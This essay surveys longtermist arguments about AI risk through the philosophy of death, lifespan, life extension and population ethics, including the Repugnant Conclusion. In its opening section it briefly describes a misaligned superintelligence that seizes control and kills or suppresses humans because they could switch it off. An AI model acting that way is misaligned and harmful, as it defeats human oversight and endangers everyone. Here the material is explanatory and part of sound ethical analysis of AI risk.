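# Death, lifespan and the value of future generations in longtermist arguments about AI risk

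## The longtermist argument about AI risk and its premises on death

Longtermism is the view that the expected effects of our acts on the value of the world lie mainly in the far future, usually taken to start about a hundred years from now. Many longtermists think that lowering the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is among the most valuable things anyone can do today, because such a catastrophe could prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. Their argument relies on claims about technology and about death: how bad it is to die, how long people can live, how long civilisation will last, and whether the world is worse if happy people who could have existed never do.

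Writers use the word "longtermism" for stronger and weaker claims. *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes it roughly as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) calls this weak longtermism and keeps "strong" for the claim that it is *the* key priority. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes the more exact claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. According to *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney), the standard arguments establish only a minimal form and leave a more expansive form open. The definition in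 the opening sentence above follows *Prudential Longtermism* (Gustafsson and Kosonen). It concerns where the effects of our acts lie and does not settle what anyone is obliged to do about them.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk* uses a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and specifies *premature* extinction. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever we do, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, identifies the catastrophe as extinction that comes too early. Similarly, every person dies, and we try to prevent people from dying sooner than they might have.

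A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Bostrom's toy example is a system that maximises the number of paperclips. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile to people, because more resources help with almost any goal and people who can switch the system off are an obstacle to it. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to take control and to kill or permanently suppress human beings. Greaves and MacAskill describe a second danger, in which an authoritarian government builds superintelligence first, uses it to dominate the world and then hands power to an AI successor that preserves the regime's ideology indefinitely. From here on, "catastrophe probability" means only the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone.

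### The argument in five premises

1. The future could contain vastly more people than the present.
2. The well-being of those people counts as much as ours, whenever they live.
3. Adding people with good lives makes the world better.
4. Superintelligence could cut that future off.
5. People alive today can lower the chance that it does.

If all five premises hold, most of the expected value of reducing AI risk lies in the far future, and that value is so large that few other uses of money or effort come close.

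Barrett and Schmidt state the standard case for longtermism with three premises: far-future people matter morally, there might be very many of them, and we can predictably affect the value of their future. The list above is longer because "far-future people matter" can cover two separate claims, that people who live in a thousand years will count as much as people who live now, and that it is good for such people to exist at all. Many people accept the first claim but deny that we have any reason to bring more people into existence, and much of the dispute over longtermism is about this second claim.

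*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) argues that people's interests matter equally whenever they live. It imagines a choice between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people the same torture in a hundred years, with nothing else at stake. It seems clear that you should spare the two. Economists discount future money because they expect people to be richer later, and an extra pound is worth less to the rich. That reason does not apply to pain. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their longtermist argument depends on this premise and would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference (counting a benefit for less only because it comes later).

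The foreseeable effects of most acts fade within a thousand years. To explain the exceptions, Greaves and colleagues picture a golf ball on a windy putting green, which rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is such a hole, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by a superintelligence might be another, since software can outlast any piece of hardware it runs on. Someone who changes the odds of either outcome affects the far future without having to forecast anything else about it.

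### A worked example

Greaves and colleagues use deliberately cautious numbers. They assume that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 10<sup>17</sup> people. If every shorter future counts as zero, multiplying by 0.1% gives an expected 10<sup>14</sup>, or a hundred trillion, future people.

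If an AI catastrophe killed everyone alive, about eight billion people would die and, in expectation, a hundred trillion others would never live, which is 12,500 for every death. Safety work that lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point (one chance in 100,000) would save, in expectation, 80,000 present lives and a billion future ones.

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. They estimate that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by at least a thousandth of a percentage point. Assuming the same reduction for a billion pounds, Greaves and colleagues conclude that a £10,000 donation could do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four lives if the same sum went to the best charities helping people in the short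 term.

These figures date from 2021 and are best read as an illustration. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of safety work, and that their case depends on how little people were spending on it at the time.

Still, the numbers are useful for finding out which assumptions the conclusion depends on. If we count only present people, a billion pounds spent on AI safety saves 80,000 lives, or 0.8 per £10,000, and the short-term charities save five times as many. But suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% rather than 0.1%, which is the median in two expert surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite. If the same money still averts one catastrophe in a hundred, it saves four million present lives, or 40 per £10,000, which is ten times as many as the short-term charities save. So the case for AI safety needs future people when the risk is small,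 but if the risk is large and can be reduced cheaply enough, the case is strong without them and counting them makes it much stronger.

### Where death enters

The example counted every death equally, but some deaths are worse than others. On the usual account, which Gustafsson and Kosonen give, how bad a death is depends largely on how much better the person's life would have been, in expectation, had they lived on. By that measure, Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion life-years in total. This would be a huge disaster, though he put it in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who thinks that death takes little or nothing from the person who dies will count even this loss as small, and has to rest the case against extinction almost entirely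 on other grounds.

The 40-year figure assumes that ordinary medicine will not greatly extend life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this figure for average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence. With superintelligence, he supposes, rejuvenation treatments could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Whether longer lives favour caution about AI depends on where the extra years come from. If ordinary medical research will deliver them anyway, a catastrophe takes 1,400 years from each person instead of 40, and running the risk looks foolish. If only superintelligence can deliver them, refusing to build it forfeits those years, and the longer the lives it could make possible, the more risk an existing person has reason to accept.

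Civilisations also have a mortality rate, usually called a hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction in a given year. The hundred trillion people above came entirely from the one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Suppose instead that some other disaster will end humanity after ten more centuries, even if AI does not. At ten billion people a century, a hundred billion people would then live in the future, and the ratio of future lives to present deaths would fall from 12,500 to about 12. Preventing one cause of extinction is worth much less if another will soon follow, just as curing one disease adds few years to the life of a patient who has three.

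A person who dies at 30 loses the years she would have had, but if her parents had never met, no one would have existed to lose them. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. Gustafsson and Kosonen list Bernard Williams, Derek Parfit and John Broome among those who deny it, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz among those who defend it. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, so missing well-being makes an outcome worse even if nobody loses it. Anyone who thinks that every loss must be a loss to somebody would leave the hundred trillion out of the sum. This changes the total more than any change to the lifespan of people or civilisations within the ranges above.

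### The premise that everyone now alive will be dead

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. It seems natural that a person who holds such a view should reject longtermism.

Almost anything we do on a large scale changes who will be born. People meet, marry and conceive at slightly different times, and as Bostrom noted in 2003, different sperm then fertilise different eggs. After a few generations, rival policies lead to separate sets of people. If existing can't be better for a person than not existing, nobody in either set is better off than they would have been under the other policy, because under that policy they would not have existed. We can then benefit only people who already exist, plus a few marginal cases such as children already conceived. They will all be dead within a century or so, so nothing we do now can make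 the far future better for anybody.

The premise that everyone now living will be dead is a forecast about biology and technology, not an ethical claim, and it usually goes unstated because it seems obvious. Gustafsson and Kosonen do state it, writing that person-affecting views lead to the rejection of longtermism *if* we can be sure, or nearly sure, that everybody now living will have died before the far future begins. Taken literally, the forecast is already false, since a few of today's babies will live past a hundred. The argument requires that at most a negligible share of existing people's expected well-being falls after the far future begins.

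Radical life extension, meaning medicine or technology that lets people now alive live for centuries or longer, would make the forecast wrong. Even a small chance of it could matter. In 2003, Bostrom thought that the poor record of technological prediction made it unwarranted to put the chance of the needed breakthroughs in our time below about 1%, and a 1% chance of an astronomically large benefit may still be an astronomically large expected benefit. Gustafsson and Kosonen build on this with Prudential Longtermism, the claim that our acts' influence on a living person's own expected well-being is mainly in the far future. If this is true of enough people now alive, longtermism follows even when only existing people count.

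The person-affecting case against longtermism needs the forecast that everyone now alive will die after a normal lifespan, but the forecast isn't sufficient. Some people who see no reason to create happy lives do see a reason not to create miserable ones (a pairing known as the Asymmetry), and they can care a great deal about the far future even if the forecast is right. Some AI catastrophes would also leave a large future population. A misaligned system might settle other stars with enormous numbers of digital minds, whose lives could go well or badly. Greaves and MacAskill argue that improving the prospects of a large population that will exist either way is good on most plausible theories, including "wide" person-affecting views, which match up the members of two populations even when they are different individuals. This doesn't follow on "narrow" views, which treat outcomes with different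 people in them as incomparable.

Basing longtermism on long lives also doesn't restore the original advice to put AI safety first. The total view supports that advice because, on that view, it hardly matters who gets to enjoy the future. A person-affecting longtermist wants particular people to enjoy it, and those people are ageing. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that their argument therefore recommends more willingness to take existential risks with AI, because fast progress plausibly raises the chance that life extension arrives in time for these people.

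### The main positions

| Position | Whose well-being counts | What an AI catastrophe takes | What follows for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Everyone who ever lives | Mostly the lives that would have come later | Safety before speed |
| Person-affecting views, with ordinary lifespans | People now alive, and perhaps those born soon | About 40 years from each of them | A serious concern among several |
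| Prudential arguments | One living person, from that person's own standpoint | Possibly thousands of years of that person's life | Both safety and speed matter |
| Arguments from present lives alone | People now alive, whatever one thinks of later generations | The remaining years of eight billion people | Depends on the size of the risk and on what AI could do for health |

Arguments that count only people alive today have been made for both caution and speed. The worked example, with a 5% risk and cheap prevention, gave a strong case for safety spending. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also counts only present lives, but argues that even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting because some 170,000 people die every day while we wait. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called this single-minded focus on people alive today the most striking thing about the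 paper, and out of character for Bostrom. The restriction can change whether a delay is justified. Suppose a five-year delay would cut the catastrophe probability by one percentage point, and superintelligence would have prevented every death in the meantime. About 310 million people would die because of the delay, while it would save 80 million present lives in expectation, so anyone counting only the living should refuse it. On the total view, with a hundred trillion people expected to follow, the same percentage point is worth a trillion lives.

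## What death takes from a person and what a much longer life would add

Most people think someone who dies at 20 loses more than someone who dies at 80, a difference that a simple count of deaths ignores. The usual explanation is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for the person who dies because it removes the good life they would otherwise have had. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that if death is bad at all, this must be why, since being dead has no unpleasant features of its own. Shakespeare has been dead three centuries longer than Proust, and nobody thinks he has therefore suffered more. Most people wouldn't regard being frozen for a few centuries as a misfortune in itself, so long as it didn't shorten their conscious life.

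In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome expresses the account as a subtraction, in which the badness of a death is the goodness of the longer life the person would have led minus the goodness of the shorter life they did lead. If the remaining years would have been miserable, the result is negative and the death was a benefit. The loss is always finite, even though we say that the dying lose everything, because they lose only the rest of their life, which can be long or short.

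### Whether death can harm the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it arrives only when we no longer exist. He also thought that everything good or bad for a person is a sensation, and the dead have none. So there is no time at which death is bad for the person who dies, and it seems to follow that it isn't bad for them at all.

Broome agrees that there is no time at which death harms the person who dies. The pain of dying doesn't supply one, because dying can be just as painful at the end of a long life. Pointing to the moment of death doesn't help either, because people can suffer a harm long after someone causes it, as when one person drops a banana skin and another slips on it later. But Broome denies that a harm must happen at a particular time. To harm someone is to make their life worse than it would have been, which is a comparison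 between two whole lives. Similarly, if an editor cuts a book's six-thousand-word last chapter, the book is shorter even though every remaining page has as many words as before. This reply works even if only sensations matter, because the longer life would have contained more good ones.

Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, thinks Epicurus and the deprivation account disagree less than they seem to. He accepts Epicurus's claim that death isn't bad in itself, but the deprivation account only needs death to be worse than living longer. An Epicurean can still insist that something is a harm only if someone undergoes it. Nagel replies that this would rule out too much. In his view, a man whose friends betray him is unfortunate even if he never finds out, and an intelligent adult reduced by a brain injury to the mental state of a contented infant has suffered a catastrophe,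 even though he doesn't mind his condition.

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added that nobody is troubled by the eternity before their own birth, so there is no reason to fear the one after death. Nagel answers that you could have died later than you will, but you could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. He admits that this answer doesn't fully satisfy him. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested imagining that people grow from spores that exist for ages before they hatch. If you hatched late, you would miss thousands of years of life, but you probably wouldn't feel about those years the way people feel about death. So having no future may be bad in a way that the number of missed years doesn't capture.

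Broome sees the same mistake in the common argument that a couple who decide against having a child harm nobody, so nothing bad has happened. He argues that the world can be worse without being worse for anyone, just as the book can be shorter although no page is. Many people will accept Broome's reply about death but resist this one. Nagel does not think Beethoven's childlessness was a misfortune for the children he never had, because a loss needs somebody to suffer it. The deprivation account therefore explains why extinction would be bad for people now alive, but leaves open whether the absence of later generations makes it worse.

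### Which future counts as lost

To work out what a death took away, we need to know how long the person could otherwise have lived. Nagel considers this the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and only the first death seems tragic, perhaps because nobody could reasonably have hoped for much more life than Tolstoy had. In the same way, blindness is no misfortune for a mole. But unlike a mole, which has never known sight, a person already knows the goods that death removes, and from the inside a life doesn't seem to have a natural limit. Nagel remarks that if people normally lived for a thousand years, a death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that as things are it may just be a more widespread one.

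We can avoid much of this in practical decisions. Broome points out that a patient choosing a treatment can consider the lives that might follow from each option, judge how good each would be and weight them by their probabilities, without settling what life she "would have led". A society making decisions about life extension or AI can do the same. The thousand years then matter in proportion to the chance that some available choice would provide them, whether or not we call missing them a tragedy.

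### Weaker ties to a distant future

If we compare whole lives, the earliest deaths are the worst, and a newborn baby or even a foetus loses more than a 20-year-old. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, like many others, found this hard to believe. He proposed that a person's stake in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely her mind now is connected to her mind then. He calls this stake her time-relative interest. The connections include memories, lasting beliefs and character traits, and desires she forms at one time and satisfies later. *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests* traces the idea to early work by Derek Parfit, who argued that it is rational to care about one's own future because of such connections. A newborn has hardly any of them, so it has only a weak interest in the life ahead, however good that life would be.

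Suppose we measure how bad a death is by the years of life it takes away, and assume for simplicity that every year is equally good. A woman who dies at 20 but would otherwise have lived to 80 loses 60 years. Another who dies at 80 but would have lived to 88 loses 8. A third also dies at 80, but an available treatment would have given her another 1,000 healthy years, so she loses 1,000. By this measure, the third death is more than 16 times as bad as the first.

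If the psychological ties weaken by 2% a year, the next year counts in full and each later year counts 2% less than the one before. (The rate is invented, and McMahan's account doesn't depend on it.) The losses then become about 35, 7.5 and 50 years. The woman with the treatment still loses the most, but only about 1.4 times as much as the 20-year-old, and offering her ten thousand years instead of one thousand would add almost nothing to her loss.

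The result depends on whether the ties keep weakening. If some traits and projects last, so that the weight never falls below a tenth, the third woman loses about 134 years. If all that matters is that each stage of her life overlaps with the next, there may be no reason to discount the thousand years.

McMahan's account also has trouble with delayed harms. Suppose a drug given during pregnancy will kill the child when she is 30. The foetus has almost no stake in what happens 30 years from now, but the drug plainly does serious harm. One answer is to count the interests she will have later as well, since at 29 she will care a great deal about living. This works because she will be alive at 29 with or without the drug. But if the woman of 80 dies now, the strong interest she would have at 500 in reaching 600 will never exist. Whether to count that interest resembles the question of whether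 to count people who will exist only if we create them. Someone who does count it has little reason left to discount the thousand years.

### Whether a very long life would become tedious

The calculation assumed that year 900 would be as good as year 30. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether every death is a misfortune or only some are, and Nagel holds that death is always an evil. Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument on the other side in his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir and has been 42 years old for 300 years. Everything bores her and leaves her indifferent. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

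Williams, unlike the Epicureans, thought that death is bad for anyone who has desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a piece of work or see a child grow up. But he argued that these desires would not last forever. If Elina's character stays the same, sooner or later everything that can happen to a person like her will have happened, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to keep life interesting, it is unclear why the present Elina should care about that later person's satisfactions.

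The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that Williams generalised from the wrong pleasures. If you climb a particular mountain to prove that you can, you may want to do it only once. But people return to music, good food and friendship for decades without tiring of them, provided they leave some time in between. The second half of Williams's argument seems weaker still when change is gradual. A ten-year-old and the adult she becomes want very different things, but few people think the child has no reason to want to grow up. McMahan's account allows for a middle position, since a changed character could reduce the child's stake in her adult years without removing it.

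The bioethicist Leon Kass makes a broader case for a limited lifespan. He argues that longer lives would bring little extra happiness, erode aspiration and love, and weaken the motive to make art and become virtuous. Mosakas finds these objections generally unpersuasive but accepts that unfair access, population pressure and the risks of the technology could still outweigh the benefits of life extension.

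Nobody has lived past 122, so there is no direct evidence about whether a much longer life would become tedious. The tedium argument is also about living forever, while Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, based on a yearly death rate of about 0.07%. If a person became bored at 600, she would have a reason to die then, assuming she were free to, but not at 80. The argument still gives us reason to doubt that a life 35 times as long would be 35 times as good.

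### Whether later years are worth less

Broome's survey of theories of a good life shows how much depends on the method of addition. On the total theory, a life with well-being g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub> and so on in its successive years has the value

G = g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>n</sub>

and any extra year improves it if that year is worth living. The average theory divides this sum by n, so an extra year improves the life only if it is better than the average of the years already lived. A thousand further years just as good as the first 80 would then add nothing. But the average theory also implies that a 20-year-old loses nothing by dying if her next 60 years would merely have been as good as her first 20, which is very hard to accept. In a lecture printed in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2023), Broome recommends the total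 theory as a default, to be held until someone finds a good argument against it. He admits that the choice comes down mostly to intuition. Health economists make a similar assumption when they measure treatments in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each of which is a year of life weighted by its quality.

Many people don't value their remaining years in proportion to their number. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once, which suggests that a second 40 years is worth less to them than the first. He models this with a standard formula from economics, using a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of the health-economics literature. If we apply the formula directly to years of equal quality, the value of a remaining life rises with its length to the power 0.74. Another 1,400 years is then worth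 about 14 times as much as another 40, which is much less than 35 times but still a large gain.

Fairness gives a different reason for favouring shorter-lived people. On the "fair innings" view in bioethics, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has been cheated of their share, so people who would otherwise fall short should have priority for health care. Bostrom observes that a fair innings depends on what lifespan is normal. If people commonly lived to 500, it would presumably be 500 years. A supporter of the view can therefore agree that an 80-year-old would gain enormously from another thousand years, and still treat a 20-year-old first.

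Bostrom separates this from what he calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live beyond it. This view is about how much the extra years are worth to the person who lives them, so it would apply even if everyone could have them. If true, it would remove much of the benefit that people hope to get from superintelligence and would favour a later launch.

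Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the ills of age. Old people today often face several illnesses at once, pain, failing abilities, loneliness and the sense of being a burden, so extra years in that condition may understandably have limited appeal. But we can infer little from this about a person of 75 with a young body, living friends and a long future. His reply works well against anyone who came to the view by watching people grow old, but less well against someone who thinks a life can be complete in the way a story can. Broome's survey includes a related idea, that a life is better for being directed towards one broad aim. Still, someone who thinks a life can be complete would have to explain why that should happen at about 70, when so many people of that age still have things they want to do.

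### What patients over 80 chose

Bostrom also appeals to the preferences of old people. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American academic medical centres, along with the relatives or others who would make decisions for them. The interviewers asked each patient how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health, a method called the time trade-off.

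On average, the patients judged a year in their current health to be worth 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health. Another 6% would have preferred two weeks or less of excellent health to a year in their current health. The surrogates who would make decisions for them overestimated how much time the patients would give up, and a fifth of the surrogates were wrong by at least three months. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time.

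*Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, in the Los Angeles Times, added that the median patient was 84 and that 41% would give up no time. The researchers excluded hospice and psychiatric patients and interviewed only people who were well enough, so the sample probably leaves out some of the people with the least to look forward to. Tsevat suggested that people adapt to illnesses they would once have thought unbearable.

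These answers are hard to reconcile with a strict full cup view. If a year at 84 were worth nothing, patients should have been willing to exchange nearly all of it for any improvement in health. The surrogates' mistakes also support Bostrom's suspicion that observers see the ills of old age and underrate the life. But the study compared only years after 80 with each other, not with a year at 30, so its results are compatible with a milder view, on which late years are worth having but worth less. We also can't infer from it how someone would feel about a 500th healthy year.

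### The loss if everyone now alive died

Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years comes from subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. At 40 years each, eight billion people would lose 320 billion life-years if everyone died tomorrow. If each would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years, the loss would be 11.2 trillion. The table applies the other accounts to the same two cases. It treats everyone as a 30-year-old, takes both lifespans as fixed and assumes every year is equally good before any discount.

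| Account | Loss with 40 years left each | Loss with 1,400 years left each |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurean view | None | None |
| Full cup at 70 | 320 billion | 320 billion |
| Time-relative interests, ties weakening by 2% a year | About 220 billion | About 400 billion |
| Diminishing value, curvature 0.26, scaled so that 40 years count as 40 | 320 billion | About 4.4 trillion |
| Deprivation account, all years equal | 320 billion | 11.2 trillion |

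All the accounts except the Epicurean view nearly agree about the left-hand column. On each of these accounts, killing everyone alive would be an enormous harm to those people even if medicine never improves. The accounts disagree about the right-hand column, where the figure ranges from equal to the left-hand figure on the full cup view to 35 times as large on the deprivation account.

If only superintelligence can provide the longer lives, the difference between the columns is what people alive today would gain from a successful launch. Anyone who thinks the distant years of a life have little value should be less willing to risk the next 40 years for them.

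## Whether each additional happy life makes the world better

Extinction would cut short the lives of everyone now alive and prevent every later birth, and the total view counts both as losses of well-being. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, defines the view exactly: one outcome is better than another if and only if its total well-being is higher, and outcomes with equal totals are equally good. In symbols, the value of an outcome is

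V = w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>

where n is the number of people who ever live, from the remote past to the remote future, and each w is one person's well-being over a whole life. Zero marks the point at which a life becomes worth living. So a life above zero improves the world and a life below zero makes it worse, however many other people there are.

### Parfit's three outcomes

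Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asks us to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two steps is bigger. Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) recounts that Parfit expected most people to choose the step from peace to 99%, while he thought the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger. When researchers later put a version of the question to the public, most people answered as he had predicted, according to the Prindle Institute (2022).

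If we count only deaths, most people are right. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. But the second war also prevents the births of everyone who would have descended from the first war's survivors. The cautious estimate puts the expected number of future people at a hundred trillion, which is over 12,000 times as many as the first war kills.

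This assumes that the survivors would rebuild and have the same prospects as we do. If they had only an even chance of recovering, the first war would destroy half of the expected future, and the two steps would be almost the same size. So on the total view, Parfit's answer is right only if recovery is more likely than not.

### From mere addition to the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view has a consequence that many people find very hard to accept, and Parfit showed that you can reach it without assuming that view. His argument compares populations like these, where the numbers measure each person's lifetime well-being.

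| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 100, and another 10 billion at 50 |
| B | The 20 billion people of A+, all at 80 |
| Z | 2 trillion people at 1 |

1. A+ is no worse than A. It adds people whose lives are worth living, and nobody else loses anything. Greaves calls this the Mere Addition Principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives the thought behind it, that extra worthwhile lives can't make an outcome worse.
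2. B is better than A+. Half the people lose 20 and the other half gain 30, so the total and the average both rise, and the inequality disappears.
3. B is therefore no worse than A. If it were worse, then A+, which is worse than B, would be worse than A as well, and step 1 rules that out.
4. The same moves lead from B to Z. Add 1.98 trillion people at 0.1, then even everyone out at 1, which again raises the total.

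So Z, where nobody's life is more than barely worth living, is no worse than A, where everyone flourishes. In Michael Huemer's version of the proof, from *In Defence of Repugnance*, the original people also become slightly happier when the new people are added. The first step is then a clear improvement, and Z comes out better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's original wording, quoted in Ryberg's *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, if other things are equal. Parfit once described such lives as free of suffering but containing nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

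Huemer accepts the conclusion and thinks our intuition against it is among the best candidates for revision. Another response keeps the total view but measures well-being with two numbers, one for higher goods such as art and friendship and one for simple pleasures. An outcome with more of the higher goods is always better, and simple pleasures matter only when the higher goods are equal. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, attributes recent versions of this idea to Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel. It blocks the argument at the evening-out step, because no amount of simple pleasure can make up for losing the last of the art. The drawback is that a tiny amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of simple pleasure.

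Mogensen connects the Repugnant Conclusion to human extinction. The total view also counts animals, and human civilisation displaces them. Terrestrial vertebrate species have declined in number by an average of 28% over forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, a planet without people might hold a Z-like population of animals, while a planet with people might hold an A-like population of humans. The total view could then favour our extinction if the animals were numerous enough. However, many wild animals may have lives that aren't worth living, and in about a billion years only our descendants could protect the biosphere from the brightening Sun. The total view therefore makes human extinction a disaster only if we also make some assumptions about animals.

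### Average, critical-level and variable-value views

Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must also reject a step of the argument. The three best-known alternatives to the total view each change how the value of a population depends on its size.

- The **average view** divides total well-being by the number of people who ever live.
- A **critical-level view** subtracts a fixed amount c from each life before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above c.
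- A **variable-value view** multiplies average well-being by a function g of population size, which rises steeply at first and then flattens out towards a ceiling.

The next table shows the value of each population, in billions of units except on the average view. Here c = 20 and g(n) = 20n/(20 + n), with n in billions. Both are invented for illustration.

| View | A | A+ | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
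| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Average | 100 | 75 | 80 | 1 |
| Critical level | 800 | 1,100 | 1,200 | −38,000 |
| Variable value | 667 | 750 | 800 | 20 |

All three alternatives rank Z last. The average view rules out the first step, mere addition, while the other two allow the move to B but not the whole way to Z.

However, the average view implies what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, that it is sometimes better to add people with terrible lives than people with good ones. If ten people each have a welfare of 100, adding one person at −50 reduces the average to about 86, while adding ten people at 50 reduces it to 75. So on the average view, adding the one person in torment is better. Parfit also imagined a hell in which any children would suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, it would be better to have them, because they would raise the average.

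Extinction can still matter a great deal on the average view. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far with an average wellbeing of 40, and that future people would average 80. A trillion future people would raise the overall average to about 76, and a hundred trillion would raise it to almost 80. Humanity's survival would therefore be very good, but a hundred trillion future people would be only slightly better than a trillion. On the total view, they would be a hundred times as good. If future people would average only 30, extinction would be better on the average view, even if all of their lives would be worth living.

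If the average includes animals or beings on other planets, the number of new lives can matter again. When the unaffected background population is much larger than the one at stake, each new life shifts the average by about the same small amount. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average view then gives the same rankings as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average well-being. Wild animals make up most of the creatures that have lived on Earth, and Mogensen notes that if their average well-being is below zero, the average view may favour human survival even if human lives are slightly worse than nothing.

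Critical-level views also have a Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 20, adding a hundred people at 10 lowers the value of the world by 1,000, while adding ten people at −50 lowers it by only 700. Raising c makes this problem worse, while lowering it brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives barely above c instead of barely above zero. Elliott Thornley argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that critical-level views can't avoid problems of both kinds. He also discusses views that replace the level with a range, where adding a life within it makes the world neither better, worse, nor exactly as good.

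On a critical-level view, the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on how good future lives will be. Suppose the critical level is 20. If a hundred trillion future people would each have a welfare of 50, each life counts as 30, and extinction is still vastly worse than the deaths it involves. If they would each have a welfare of 15, each life counts as −5, and it would be better if they never existed.

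Variable-value views treat small populations much as the total view does and large ones much as the average view does. They limit how valuable a population can be at any given quality of life, however large it grows, which makes a very long future less important. But they too imply the Sadistic Conclusion. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson use plausible figures for how many people ever live and how well off they are. They find that two leading versions become almost identical to the total view if they are to approve of even a very weak form of mere addition. These versions then imply conclusions that should seem repugnant to people who adopted them to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

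Greaves surveys several impossibility theorems which prove that no ranking of populations can satisfy every requirement that people find compelling. A nasty implication is therefore not enough to refute any one of these views, since its rivals have nasty implications too. On extinction, the views disagree most about how good future lives have to be for their absence to count as a loss. Under the total view, they need only be worth living, while under the others they usually have to be better than that. If future people will be far better off than anyone has been so far, all four views can treat their absence as a serious loss, although they differ on how much the loss grows with the number of people.

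### Whether new people can replace existing ones

On the total view, a good year adds the same value whether it comes at the end of an old life or the start of a new one. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) illustrates this with two possible futures. In one, five billion people live for 100 years and are then replaced by another five billion who also live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. If every year is equally good, the two futures are equally good on the total view, because each contains a trillion life-years.

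On the total view, if a new life contributes as much well-being as a death took away, and nothing else changes, the world is no worse. In this sense existing people are replaceable. A death still counts as a loss, and it usually brings grief and fear that a birth elsewhere does not undo. Someone who holds the total view can also believe in a right not to be killed, because a ranking of outcomes does not settle what people may do to each other.

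Many people think it is better for the same total amount of life to be divided among fewer people who live longer. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, says it is hard to find a fully compelling justification for this view, and offers a new one meant to cover animals and humanity as a whole. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to prefer the society with fewer, longer lives, and concludes that countries like Britain and the United States shouldn't spend health-care money on extending the normal lifespan.

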